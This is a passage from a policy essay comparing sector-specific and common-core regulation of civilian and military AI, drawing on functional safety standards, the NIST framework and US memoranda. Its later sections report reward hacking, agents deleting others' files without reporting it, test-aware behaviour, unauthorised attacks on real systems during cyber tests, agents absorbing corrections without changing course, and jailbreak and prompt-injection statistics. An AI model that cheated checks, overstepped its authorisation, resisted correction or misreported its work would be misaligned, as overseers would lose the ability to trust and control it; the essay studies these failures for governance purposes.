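Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is also weaker for agents. They wrote in 2024 that a model can't judge a request because it lacks the context. An agent that can read a person's letters and bank statements has more of the context than any regulator, so it makes more sense to test how the agent behaves. The company that makes the agent is the obvious one to require to do this. Some dangers may also appear before there is any product to regulate. Korzekwa (2023) argues in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* that many policy proposals ignore the realities of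 building powerful AI safely. A model that could attack computer networks while its makers were still testing it wouldn't belong to medicine, transport or any other sector.

### Whether defence is one more sector

Defence looks like an ordinary sector if the case for sectoral regulation rests on expertise. Officers know what a target list is for, as doctors know what a retinal scan is for, and Directive 3000.09, the US Defense Department's policy on autonomous weapons, is the kind of specialised rule that supporters of this approach want. The EU AI Act takes a similar approach to aircraft and cars, applying its requirements through those sectors' own safety laws.

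The Pentagon both uses AI weapons and regulates them. It writes the directive, conducts the reviews and grants the waivers. By contrast, the United States government runs hospitals for veterans, but the medical devices in them need authorisation from the FDA, which doesn't run the hospitals. The Pentagon's reviewers may be careful and honest, but they answer to the same defence secretary as the commanders who want the weapons. Congress is the main outside check, and it learns of most decisions from the Pentagon.

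Sector regulators also depend on people outside the industry to tell them what has gone wrong. In the Waymo case, journalists reported the first incident, police wrote tickets, and the Austin school district counted its own cases, which had reached 20 by early December 2025 according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*. None of them needed permission from Waymo or NHTSA. After the strike on the school in Minab, the families had no regulator to write to, and the public knows about the cause only through journalists' accounts of an inquiry that the Pentagon still hadn't published nine months later.

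## The case for a common core with rules added for each field

Sector regulators know their own fields, but when an AI agent misreads a patient's letter, the harm can spread across several fields and a single regulator may not find the fault. Supporters of a common core would keep those regulators and give them a shared method. Everyone who builds or uses AI would follow the same steps and describe them in the same terms: state what the system is for, work out whom it could hurt, test it, keep records, put a named person in charge and investigate failures. Rules for each field would then set how often a system may fail and which uses are banned. A shop, a hospital and a military headquarters using the same model would all test it for reliance on out-of-date records. A health regulator would decide how many misranked patients are too many, and the law of armed conflict would still govern whom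 soldiers may attack.

Engineers have used roughly this approach since the late 1990s in functional safety, the discipline of making sure that control and protection systems work when lives depend on them. Its history is the best evidence that a common core can work, though it also suggests that AI will be a harder case.

### One standard for many kinds of machine

The International Electrotechnical Commission published the first parts of its standard IEC 61508 in 1998 and revised it in 2010. The standard covers electrical, electronic and programmable systems that perform a safety function, such as a controller that shuts a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. Engineers can apply it directly in an industry that has no standard of its own, and committees can base a new one on it.

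The method starts from the hazard. If the pressure in a tank would reach a dangerous level about once in ten years, and the operator and the regulator will tolerate one rupture in 5,000 years, the shut-off system may fail at most once in every 500 times it has to act. IEC 61508 converts this figure into one of four safety integrity levels (SILs), each ten times stricter than the one below.

| Level | Function that has to act once a year or less: chance of a dangerous failure each time | Function in frequent or constant use: dangerous failures per hour |
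|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million |

The tank needs a SIL 2 shut-off system. IEC 61508 lets companies, industries and regulators decide how much risk they will tolerate, so the figure of 5,000 years doesn't come from the standard. The standard provides the arithmetic and vocabulary, and specifies the work engineers must do before they can claim a safety integrity level.

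Engineers can calculate these failure rates for hardware, because parts wear out and break more or less at random. Software doesn't wear out, and a bug causes the same failure whenever the same conditions arise. For software, IEC 61508 instead lists design and testing techniques, and at higher levels it recommends more of them and calls for more independent checking. Another person in the company may be enough to assess a SIL 1 system, but a SIL 4 system calls for an outside organisation.

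### What each industry changed

The car industry's version, ISO 26262, came out in 2011. It accounts for the driver, who can sometimes prevent an accident after a part fails. Engineers rate each hazard on how badly it could injure people, how often the car is in a situation where the hazard could cause harm, and how many drivers could still avoid that harm. Together, these ratings give a level from A to D. An airbag that goes off by itself on a motorway would typically be level D, and a dead rear light level A. These levels don't correspond exactly to SILs.

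IEC 61511, the standard for process plants such as refineries, was published in 2003. It keeps the four SILs but advises engineers to avoid designs that need a single SIL 4 function. It applies to the companies that design and run plants, while the makers of sensors and controllers still work to IEC 61508. A manufacturer can therefore test a controller once and sell it to both a refinery and a paper mill, and each buyer works out whether it is good enough for its own hazards. A company that sells the same AI model to a shop and a hospital is in much the same position.

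European railways have their own signalling standards, which also use four levels. Railway engineers set a tolerable rate for each hazard, and the signals that keep trains apart usually need SIL 4.

Civil aviation has its own rules, partly because it developed them earlier. By the early 1980s US regulators had linked the severity of a failure to how rare it must be, and the industry had a software standard, DO-178. A failure that could bring down an airliner must be expected less than once in a billion flight hours. The current version, DO-178C, grades software from A to E and sets 71 objectives at level A and 26 at level D, but it sets no failure rate for the software itself. Aviation regulators also approve a whole type of aircraft before it carries passengers, so they had less use for a standard aimed at separate protection systems. Those systems usually bring a machine to a safe state,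 for example by stopping a train, but an aircraft in mid-flight has no such state and its controls must keep working.

Aviation therefore follows the same reasoning as IEC 61508 but uses different levels. Many military aircraft programmes also use DO-178C, although the US military ranks accidents on its own risk matrix. Software testing for an airliner has more in common with testing for a military transport plane than with testing for a refinery.

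### Whether AI meets the same conditions

Functional safety worked because engineers could measure or calculate failure rates and list the hazards in advance. Some AI systems meet both conditions. LumineticsCore, the FDA-authorised eye-screening software, has one job and one main dangerous failure, missing a sick patient. It misses about one in eight, which falls short of even SIL 1, the lowest safety level, which allows at most one failure in ten. The FDA still had good reasons to accept that rate. This supports the common-core position, because the same measurement can lead to different decisions in different fields.

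Rarer failures take much more testing to measure. Testers who see no failures need about 300 trials to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1 in 100, and about 30,000 trials for 1 in 10,000. To reach the same confidence for the least strict end of SIL 4 in constant use, they would have to run one machine for about 34,000 years without a dangerous failure, or 10,000 identical machines for more than three years. Engineers avoid such long tests by adding up the known failure rates of the parts. Nobody can do that for a neural network, because its parts don't fail separately, and testers have to start counting again after the model is retrained.

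The trials also have to resemble real use, and an enemy can change the conditions so that they no longer do. In 2017 attackers planted malware, now known as Triton, in the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant. Controllers of that type had SIL 3 certification, but the calculation behind a SIL assumes that parts fail by accident. The process industry's current standard also requires a security assessment of safety systems. Deliberate attack is normal for a military targeting system, so a failure rate measured on a test range may not hold for long after the fighting starts.

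Car engineers were among the first to find that they couldn't list every hazard. The safety standard ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, but a driver-assistance camera can work exactly as designed and still mistake a pale lorry for the sky. The industry had to write another standard, ISO 21448, which requires engineers to search for situations that the system handles badly even when nothing is broken. In 2024 the industry added a specification for AI in road vehicles. The problem is worse for a general-purpose model, because its maker doesn't know what customers will use it for.

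The standards bodies have been cautious. IEC 61508 recommends against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report published in 2024, sorts AI technology into three classes: those that existing safety standards can cover, those that need extra measures, and those for which nobody yet knows a sufficient method.

A common way round the problem is to put simple, conventional safeguards around the AI. The hospital could add a fixed rule that no patient with chest pain goes to the bottom of the queue, whatever the model recommends. The headquarters could check every proposed target against an ordinary database of protected sites. Both checks are inexpensive, and engineers can test them with established methods. They help only if they fail independently of the model. If the target list and the list of protected sites come from the same out-of-date map, the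 school will appear as a target and be missing from the protected sites. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and IEC 61508 requires them to look for it. A similar requirement would make sense in a common core for AI, and it doesn't depend on knowing how often the model is wrong.

### The NIST framework and its profiles

The nearest thing to an IEC 61508 for AI in the United States is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government standards agency, published as version 1.0 in January 2023. It is voluntary and covers AI in any field. It divides the work into four functions:

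- Govern: set policies, assign responsibility and train people. This applies throughout the other three.
- Map: describe what the system is for, who will use it, whom it affects and what could go wrong.
- Measure: test the system and track its risks, with numbers where possible and expert judgment where not.
- Manage: decide which risks to deal with first, deal with them, and respond to failures, if necessary by switching the system off.

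For the hospital, mapping would mean noticing that the model reads old lists of medicines. Measuring would mean counting how often that changes a patient's place in the queue, and managing might mean blocking any list more than a month old. A headquarters could follow the same steps with its maps. But the framework has nothing like a SIL to specify how many errors are acceptable, and NIST states that it does not prescribe risk tolerance.

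Profiles are meant to add detail by applying the four functions to a particular setting, and NIST gives hiring and fair housing as examples. An organisation can also write one profile of its current practice and another of its target, then compare them to find the gaps. NIST's July 2024 profile for generative AI describes 12 risks that recur across fields, including confidently stated falsehoods, and suggests more than 200 actions. A health regulator could put an error limit into a profile for triage tools, but nobody has to write such a profile or follow one.

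The shared vocabulary is also less stable than an engineering standard. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, diversity and climate change.

The Pentagon's Responsible AI Toolkit, which its digital and AI office released in November 2023, adapts NIST's framework and the accompanying playbook to the department's five principles. Supporters of a common core have roughly this in mind, a civilian method with a military layer on top. But the toolkit was guidance for project teams and could not be used to stop a project. It probably carries little weight now that the department's January 2026 strategy treats "responsible AI" as an obstacle to remove.

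Data handling may be the easiest part of the core to share. *Bytes and Battles* (Afina and Grand-Clément, CIGI, 2024) draws on civilian practice for lessons that armed forces could use. It describes the stages of handling data, from collection and cleaning to storage and deletion. One stage is "data hygiene", which means keeping data accurate and relevant for its purpose after the first clean-up. The shop's recipe, the hospital's list of medicines and the headquarters' map all went wrong at this stage.

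### Two tracks in the US government

The US government has come closer than most to one set of procedures for civilian and military AI. Its civilian rules are in Memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), issued by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises federal agencies. The memorandum sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. A use can qualify even if a person oversees it.

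The memorandum lists 15 kinds of use that officials must presume to be high-impact. They include diagnosing patients and assessing their risk, deciding who gets benefits, and using "kinetic or non-kinetic measures for attack" that could seriously injure people. Most military attacks would involve systems outside the memorandum's scope, but its drafters evidently saw no difficulty in putting attacks and benefits decisions in one category.

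For each high-impact use, an agency must:

- test the system before deployment, in a way that reflects expected conditions
- write an impact assessment, have someone in the agency who did not work on the system review it, and get a signature from the official who accepts the risk
- monitor the system for harm and for changes in its data or surroundings
- train the people who operate it
- provide suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable
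- give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate
- offer users and the public a way to comment, where appropriate.

An agency that doesn't comply must stop using the AI, but small pilot projects are exempt. The agency's chief AI officer can also waive a practice if following it would increase the overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". Officers must report waivers to OMB within 30 days, renew them every year and, where the law allows, publish a summary.

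The first five practices would work in a military headquarters with little change, but the appeals and public comments would not.

The memorandum does not cover AI used as part of a "national security system". Federal law defines these systems by what they do, so the term includes weapons, intelligence work, the command of forces and systems for classified information, but not routine administration such as payroll and personnel. The Pentagon's software for ranking applicants for an office job therefore generally falls under the civilian rules. The EU AI Act does not settle whether its rules cover such software. Intelligence agencies don't have to follow the minimum practices, though OMB encourages them to.

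Lawyers drew this line without anyone having shown that the risks were different. When OMB (2024) issued the previous version of the memorandum, it explained that the executive order behind it reserved national security systems for a separate memorandum. President Biden signed that memorandum in October 2024, and its companion, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), set out detailed rules. The framework required agencies to catalogue and monitor high-impact uses, and it banned some uses outright, including taking people out of decisions on launching nuclear weapons. Every federal use of AI had to come under either the civilian memorandum or the framework, which closed the gap between the two. On paper, at least, this was a common structure with field-specific bans.

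The framework lasted less than two years. In June 2026, the White House issued NSPM-11, the memorandum that also ordered the rewrite of Directive 3000.09. It rescinded the Biden-era memorandum on national security AI "and associated guidance", which presumably includes the framework. OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body, must write a replacement policy with implementation and reporting requirements.

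The instruction to match the civilian rules leaves room for differences. The two bodies "shall" issue a policy, but the policy "should" maximise consistency with rules such as M-25-21, and only "to the extent appropriate". It must also fit the memorandum's push for faster adoption. The text does not specify which of the seven practices must carry over. The definitions of AI also differ, since NSPM-11 takes its definition from one statute and M-25-21 takes its from another, a defence act.

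The policy was due on September 3, 2026, but none seems to have been made public by early December. NSPM-11 doesn't require publication and also orders a classified annex, so a policy may exist that outsiders can't see. If none exists, there may currently be no government-wide rules for AI in national security systems, only the departments' own policies.

Outside observers disagree about which way the administration is heading. EPIC, a US privacy group, complains in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that NSPM-11 "pays lip service" to constitutional rights. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, considers the memorandum and an executive order from the same week more careful than the administration's approach in 2025. The missing policy would be the best evidence of which reading is right.

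A week after NSPM-11, the president signed a cybersecurity memorandum that handles the same problem much more firmly. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) requires national security systems to meet or exceed NIST's cybersecurity standards unless the Committee on National Security Systems provides otherwise. The committee can adapt a standard to military or intelligence needs, but if it does nothing, the civilian standard applies, whereas under NSPM-11 no common rule would apply. Cybersecurity is an easier case, because a spy agency and a tax office both want to keep intruders out, and neither has to decide how many deaths are acceptable. But testing, record-keeping and staff training are similar enough to cybersecurity in this respect that the same wording could work for them.

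### Whether a core that fits everything constrains anything

The main objection to a common core is that a rule general enough for a shop, a hospital and a military headquarters will be too vague to constrain any of them. The literature on military AI gives this some support. Afina and Persi Paoli (2025), in *The Nuts and Bolts of the Governance of Military Artificial Intelligence*, note that governance efforts widely recognise how technical the subject is, but that the details of how regulation will work are "consistently missing". Unal and Richard (2024), in *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, a paper for the UN's disarmament office, point out that states haven't agreed on a definition of AI.

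The United States has also cut back its civilian rules. According to Covington's *OMB Issues First Trump 2.0-Era Requirements* (2025), the previous memorandum required agencies to assess the effect of some AI on equity, notify people harmed by a decision and let people opt out. M-25-21 dropped all three requirements. An army could never have followed the last two, so the civilian and military rules are now easier to align, but only because civilians have lost some protection. Anyone who negotiates a shared core will be similarly tempted to delete any rule that one side can't follow.

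The functional safety standard IEC 61508 is a reasonable test of the objection, because it is also general and leaves others to decide how much risk is tolerable. It still constrains engineers. Its safety integrity levels are numbers, so a claim to have reached one can turn out to be false. At the higher levels, someone independent checks the claim. And although the standard is voluntary, regulators and customers ask for it. Britain's safety regulator, for example, treats it as a benchmark for good practice.

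The NIST framework has none of these features. M-25-21 is somewhere in between, with an internal reviewer, a duty to stop using systems that don't comply, and public summaries of waivers. But it requires testing but not a pass mark, so an agency could find that a triage tool misranks one patient in five, record the result and keep using the tool, as long as the right official signs.

Safety engineering has also failed at times. Boeing's 737 MAX went through aviation's full safety process, but its engineers underrated the danger of a system that could push the nose down because of one faulty sensor. They had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. A strict method gives a wrong answer when it starts from a wrong assumption, and a defence ministry could repeat the error by assuming that its officers will catch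 the model's mistakes.

The objection seems right about existing AI cores but wrong about common cores in general. A core can constrain people without containing the thresholds. It can require every field to set its own, write them down before testing starts and have someone independent compare the results with them. The hospital's limit might be one dangerous misranking in 1,000 patients, and the headquarters might limit how often a protected building gets onto the target list. Neither limit would help the other organisation decide what to tolerate. A ministry that refused to set any limit would at least have to admit it to whoever enforces the core.

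Exceptions can work in the same way. According to CIGI, EU data protection law, where it applies, lets states restrict people's rights for defence or national security only if each restriction is necessary and proportionate, which rules out a blanket exemption. A common core for AI could let a defence ministry drop the duty to hear appeals from people on a target list, but still require it to explain why it dropped the duty to check how old its maps are.

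## Whether AI systems fail in the same ways at low and high stakes

A common core is worth having only if the organisations that follow it run into some of the same failures. Supporters of common rules argue in three steps:

1. Some failures come from how developers build AI systems, not from where people use them.
2. A rule should apply wherever the cause it targets is present.
3. Those failures therefore justify rules that apply in every field.

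The claim about causes is empirical, and researchers gathered a lot of evidence on it in 2025 and 2026, mostly from software and cybersecurity. The claim about where rules should apply is harder to defend. Both claims concern faults in the AI system itself, not bad records or people who trust a machine too readily.

### Conditions that differ from training

The patterns a model learns from its training data may not hold elsewhere, a mismatch engineers call distribution shift. The model's output often shows no sign of the mismatch, because its confidence can be as high for an unfamiliar case as for a familiar one.

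In an early medical example from 2018, John Zech and colleagues trained a neural network to find pneumonia on chest X-rays from two hospital systems. It scored 0.93 on new X-rays from those systems and 0.82 on X-rays from a third, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. About a third of the X-rays from one of the first two systems showed pneumonia, against about 1% from the other, and a network could tell almost perfectly which system an X-ray came from. Recognising the hospital helped the network guess the diagnosis, but only at hospitals it had seen before.

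Defense One reported in 2021 that the US Air Force had trained an experimental program to spot a missile in images taken at a slant, then tested it on images that another sensor had taken from almost directly overhead. The program was right about 25% of the time, though its confidence score was 90%. Major General Daniel Simpson, who described the experiment, blamed the training data.

The hospital and Air Force systems failed for the same reason, which is good evidence for the first step of the argument. But both systems were narrow and are now old. General-purpose models learn from far more varied data, so a new camera angle may cause them fewer errors. However, developers also train these models to behave safely, and incidents in 2026 suggest that this training can fail to carry over to unfamiliar situations too.

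### Pursuing the measured target

Developers train models partly by scoring their results and reinforcing whatever earns a high score. The score is only a proxy for what the developers want, so a model can raise it in ways they didn't intend. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines this failure, reward hacking, as "satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent". Reward hacking is hard to measure because the people or models that review an agent's work can miss a well-hidden shortcut.

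Gray Swan, an AI security company, published cheating rates for 20 models in December 2026. It ran each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeated each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a large file another team was still using and finished without reporting it. In Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Faisal reports a rate of 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

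Models doing identical tasks therefore differed almost eightyfold, which suggests that much of the cause lies in how their makers trained them. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reached a similar view from hacking exercises, in which a model must find a hidden string of characters without breaking the rules. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model sometimes tried to cheat, and that more capable models cheated neither more nor less than others. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports a rate of 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

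A configuration mistake made one of the institute's exercises impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own test systems, and set off a security alert. Asking models about their conduct afterwards didn't help much, since they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

Cheating can also spread between agents. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that shared a record of their work. When Vaid told the agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated before seeing anyone else's submission. Of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too. Rejecting the cheat gave little protection, as 34% still cheated after an AI reviewer rejected one. The habit also carried over to a new problem, where 70% of agents that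 had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record.

Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the inference that small-scale cheating is a warning about settings where more is at stake. Supporters of common rules need that inference to hold, and there is some evidence for it. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that Anthropic researchers found in August that models which learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour. But Gray Swan's figure is an average over all 25 scenarios, so it doesn't show whether a model cheats less when a mistake would be more serious.

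### Inputs that someone has manipulated

People can also deliberately make a system fail by changing its input. A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text, so a sentence hidden in a customer's email can act as an instruction. Security researchers call this prompt injection. They call it jailbreaking when users get a model to ignore its safety training.

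Gray Swan pays members of the public to attack AI models. In its published tally, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts on 26 models and succeeded 157,308 times, or 2.8% of the time. An attacker can keep trying, and if every attempt had an independent 2.8% chance, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 94% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.972^100). Attempts aren't independent, since only 1,179 of the participants ever succeeded. In the November 2026 competition, success rates per attempt ranged from 0.3% against the most resistant model to 11.4% against the weakest. Even at 0.3%, 100 independent attempts would give a 26% chance of at least one success. In an earlier competition in spring 2025, Gray Swan (2025) recorded 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts, or 3.4%, but the tasks and models were different, so the small drop since then is weak evidence that models have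 become more resistant.

A well-known military example is a trial of a robot sentry for the Pentagon's research agency, which the defence analyst Paul Scharre recounts in his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*. Engineers trained the robot to detect people by having US Marines walk around it for several days. Eight Marines then tried to reach it undetected, and all succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box and another dressed as a fir tree.

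The Marines exploited a gap in the training data, while a prompt injection exploits the mixing of instructions with the material a model reads, so "manipulation" covers failures with at least two causes. A model that ranks targets from written intelligence reports would share the weakness of the shop's chatbot, because both read text that strangers can influence, but a drone's camera software would not. A common rule on prompt injection would therefore cover many military systems, but not all.

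### Behaviour in tests and behaviour in use

Testers can try only a sample of the situations a system will meet, and their results can mislead them even about the situations they try. NIST describes one cause, solution contamination, in which an agent solves a test task using information it wouldn't have in real work. A capable model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

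In a civilian case, Anthropic reviewed the behaviour of its Claude Mythos Preview model for 24 hours before using it more widely as an agent within the company. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the most worrying behaviour appeared only later, while staff were using the model under monitoring. Long tasks on a network are hard to reproduce in a one-day review.

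The clearest security cases are four incidents in which Claude models gained access to outsiders' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In a September 2026 assessment, Anthropic found that the models repeatedly interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and kept pursuing the task when doing so could cause harm. The company had not detected the problem in its checks before release, and it had never tested models on an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. When staff built one, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%.

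Anthropic searched roughly 481 million records of model activity, examined the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, and found no other case as severe as these incidents. It considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has asked Claude to attack anything. That is reassuring for the shop, but less so for a military cyber unit, which would ask for that kind of work.

UK AISI's tests led to a similar incident in July 2026. The institute found that in 10 of 122 runs, an agent had acted against real people or organisations without permission. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of those were among Mythos 5's 43 runs. In the worst case, the model tried to get harmful code into a stranger's software project, but the project's maintainer rejected it. UK AISI found no evidence of harm.

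In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the institute then tested whether better information would have stopped the model. They replayed the worst run in a simulation and added more and more evidence that the target was a real person with no connection to the exercise. As the evidence grew, Mythos 5 more often said, when asked directly, that an attack would hurt someone and was out of bounds. But when it resumed the task, it attacked in every run, even with 16 pieces of added evidence. After the researchers added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs. That instruction was in a summary of the model's earlier work, though, and not in its orders, where a user would normally put it.

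Six of the seven models compared often attacked in situations where, when asked, they answered that an attack would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and actions depended on the question's wording. When the researchers asked only whether the person was real, they found a clear gap in three models.

The best evidence that some failures recur whatever the stakes is probably that the model's conduct barely changed when researchers raised the apparent stakes. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that safety training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, though they couldn't check this without details of the training. Anthropic reported a similar gap between words and conduct in a business test, where Claude Fable 5 described price-fixing as unethical and later justified joining a price-fixing scheme. But Anthropic also found that Claude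 Opus 4.7 did change its behaviour, attacking much less often once researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

Newer models may have improved less than they appear to have. Claude Opus 5.5 did not attack, but Järviniemi and colleagues think this was partly because it noted more often in its reasoning that someone might be testing it. They left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the comparison because it recognised simulations too often. In UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), that model made unsanctioned attacks more often than two of its predecessors. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model writes in its reasoning that the setting is simulated.

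Armed forces test most things in exercises, so they have particular reason to worry about a model that behaves well because it detects an exercise. Such a model could pass every trial and then behave differently in a war.

### Six failures of military agents

In *The Controllability Trap*, Sahoo (2026) identifies six failures that could cause people to lose control of AI agents in a military operation. Each comes from something that agents can do and older automation largely could not. For example, a drone that flies between fixed points can't misunderstand an order, because nobody gives it orders in ordinary language. The civilian examples in the table are hypothetical.

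| Failure | What goes wrong | Possible civilian example |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretive divergence | The agent acts on a reading of an instruction that the operator didn't intend | Told to clear old orders, a shop's agent cancels some that haven't shipped |
| Correction absorption | The agent accepts a correction but hardly changes what it does | Told to stop favouring one clinic, a booking agent still sends it most patients |
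| Belief resistance | The agent's own evidence outweighs the operator's judgment | A fraud-checking agent keeps blocking a customer whom staff have cleared |
| Commitment irreversibility | Small, permitted steps add up to something nobody can undo | A purchasing agent spends a year's budget in small orders |
| State divergence | After a long run, the operator no longer knows what the agent is doing | A manager approves a step in a plan that the agent has dropped |
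| Cascade severance | Agents treat each other's odd behaviour as a threat, and the group stops responding to people | Stock agents at several branches block one another's deliveries |

None of the six failures seems specific to the military, and Sahoo accepts that any agent with the same abilities faces related problems. The best public evidence for them comes from civilian or cybersecurity work. The deleted storage file is a small example of commitment irreversibility. In one of Anthropic's four incidents, a research model spent a long time checking whether the internet it had reached was real and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. This looks like an early form of belief resistance. In Vaid's experiments, bad behaviour spread through groups of agents. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But these agents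 copied each other, whereas Sahoo describes agents that defend themselves against each other.

In war, an enemy also tries to cause these failures. Sahoo illustrates this with an invented mission in which eight drones watch a river crossing. After 23 minutes, an enemy feeds them false sensor data, and three of the drones' agents accept it. The commander tells them to ignore the false target. Two comply, but the third moves only 40% of its sensor time elsewhere.

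Sahoo proposes to catch such problems with a Control Quality Score, which is the lowest of six measures, one for each failure. Each measure runs from 0 to 1, and a system must limit what its agents may do as the score falls. Below 0.6 they may take only reversible actions, and below 0.2 they fall back on a preset safe behaviour. In the example, the score drops from 0.92 to 0.58, the commander resets the third agent's assessment, and the group returns to normal 45 minutes into the mission. The example illustrates how the score is meant to work but isn't evidence that it would, and Sahoo notes that the six measures still need calibrating on real systems.

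Using the lowest measure instead of the average is sensible, because an agent that understands orders perfectly but ignores corrections isn't under control, and an average would hide that. A hospital could use the same score.

### The same cause can need different remedies

The weak point in the argument for common rules is the step from shared causes of failure to shared rules. That step holds only if the same remedy works wherever the cause appears, and Sahoo's own proposal gives a reason for doubt. If falling scores restrict what drones may do, an enemy can feed them odd data to lower their scores and take them out of the fight. Sahoo calls this "denial-of-governance" and suggests varying the thresholds and keeping them secret. A hospital would rarely face such an attack, and would probably want staff to know the thresholds.

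The four failures of the system itself divide in a similar way. A hospital that buys a new scanner can stop using its AI until someone has tested it on the new images. An army often can't wait, because the enemy changes the conditions, which is why Directive 3000.09 stresses reprogramming weapons quickly. A shop can limit the damage from a manipulated chatbot by capping the refunds it may offer. A tool that recommends targets has no obvious equivalent, beyond requiring a person to decide.

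Cheating is easiest to control where someone soon learns the true result. A customer whose parcel never arrives will complain within days. UK AISI regards cheating as especially dangerous where success is hard to verify or unintended actions have serious consequences, and gives military decision-making as an example of the second. Military results are often hard to verify too, since an army may never learn who was in a building it destroyed. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) write that agents have become good at programming partly because errors there show up quickly, and that they do worse in fields such as law, where a qualified person has to judge the result.

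Reid and colleagues also show that the possible remedies depend on who governs the setting. An organisation that runs every agent in a system can change any of them. Organisations that share a platform need to agree on rules. On the open internet, no single organisation can impose a fix. By the same reasoning, an army can control its own agents as firmly as a hospital can, but it can't expect the enemy's agents to follow any agreement.

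Some remedies work in every setting. Both UK AISI and Anthropic found that a model's account of its conduct is unreliable evidence. One of Anthropic's monitors, which read the models' written reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to classify the targets as simulated. Requiring every user to record what an agent did, and to check those records without relying on the agent's explanation, would suit a shop, a hospital and a military headquarters equally well. So would requiring model makers to warn every customer about a known fault.

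Blocking tools that work well may not suit every customer. Anthropic found that the filters it ships with Claude Fable 5 would have stopped the three incidents it studied in depth. The tests ran without them, as cybersecurity tests usually do, because the filters would interfere with the exercise, and they would presumably interfere with a military hacking unit's work too.

Shared failures therefore justify common duties to look for, record and report them, but each field may need its own way of limiting the damage.

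### What is missing from the military side

There is plenty of public evidence on civilian AI, but its quality varies. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents. A classifier rated 79% of them as causing no real damage or a loss the user could recover, and 3.4% as severe. People choose what to complain about and nobody has verified the reports, so they can't be used to estimate a failure rate. They are still useful for seeing the range of harm that people describe from ordinary use.

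There is no comparable public collection for weapons or targeting software. The Air Force figure of 25% is public because a general mentioned it, and the Marines' trial because Scharre wrote about it. Both concern experiments, not systems in the field. Some secrecy is reasonable, since an enemy could use a published failure rate to decide where to attack. But because of that secrecy, the evidence that military AI fails in the same ways as civilian AI is mostly that the two use similar technology, along with results from cybersecurity tests that resemble some military work. The claim that military AI fails differently has no better support.

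Sahoo suggests a compromise in which technical details stay classified, but armed forces tell civilian overseers that an incident happened, who was accountable and what the forces changed in response. The Senate's draft defence bill includes a failure repository that could hold similar information, if Congress keeps it in the bill. Such reports would show which failures happen in the field, but not whether they have the same cause as civilian failures.

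To test this directly, testers would give one version of a model matched tasks, such as ranking delayed parcels, emergency patients and possible targets from records with the same planted errors. They would change the subject and the stated consequences of a mistake separately, count the failures, and repeat the test with several models. If the models that did worst with parcels also did worst with targets, it would make sense to test them once for all users. A defence ministry could publish only the models' ranking, which would tell an enemy much less than their failure rates.

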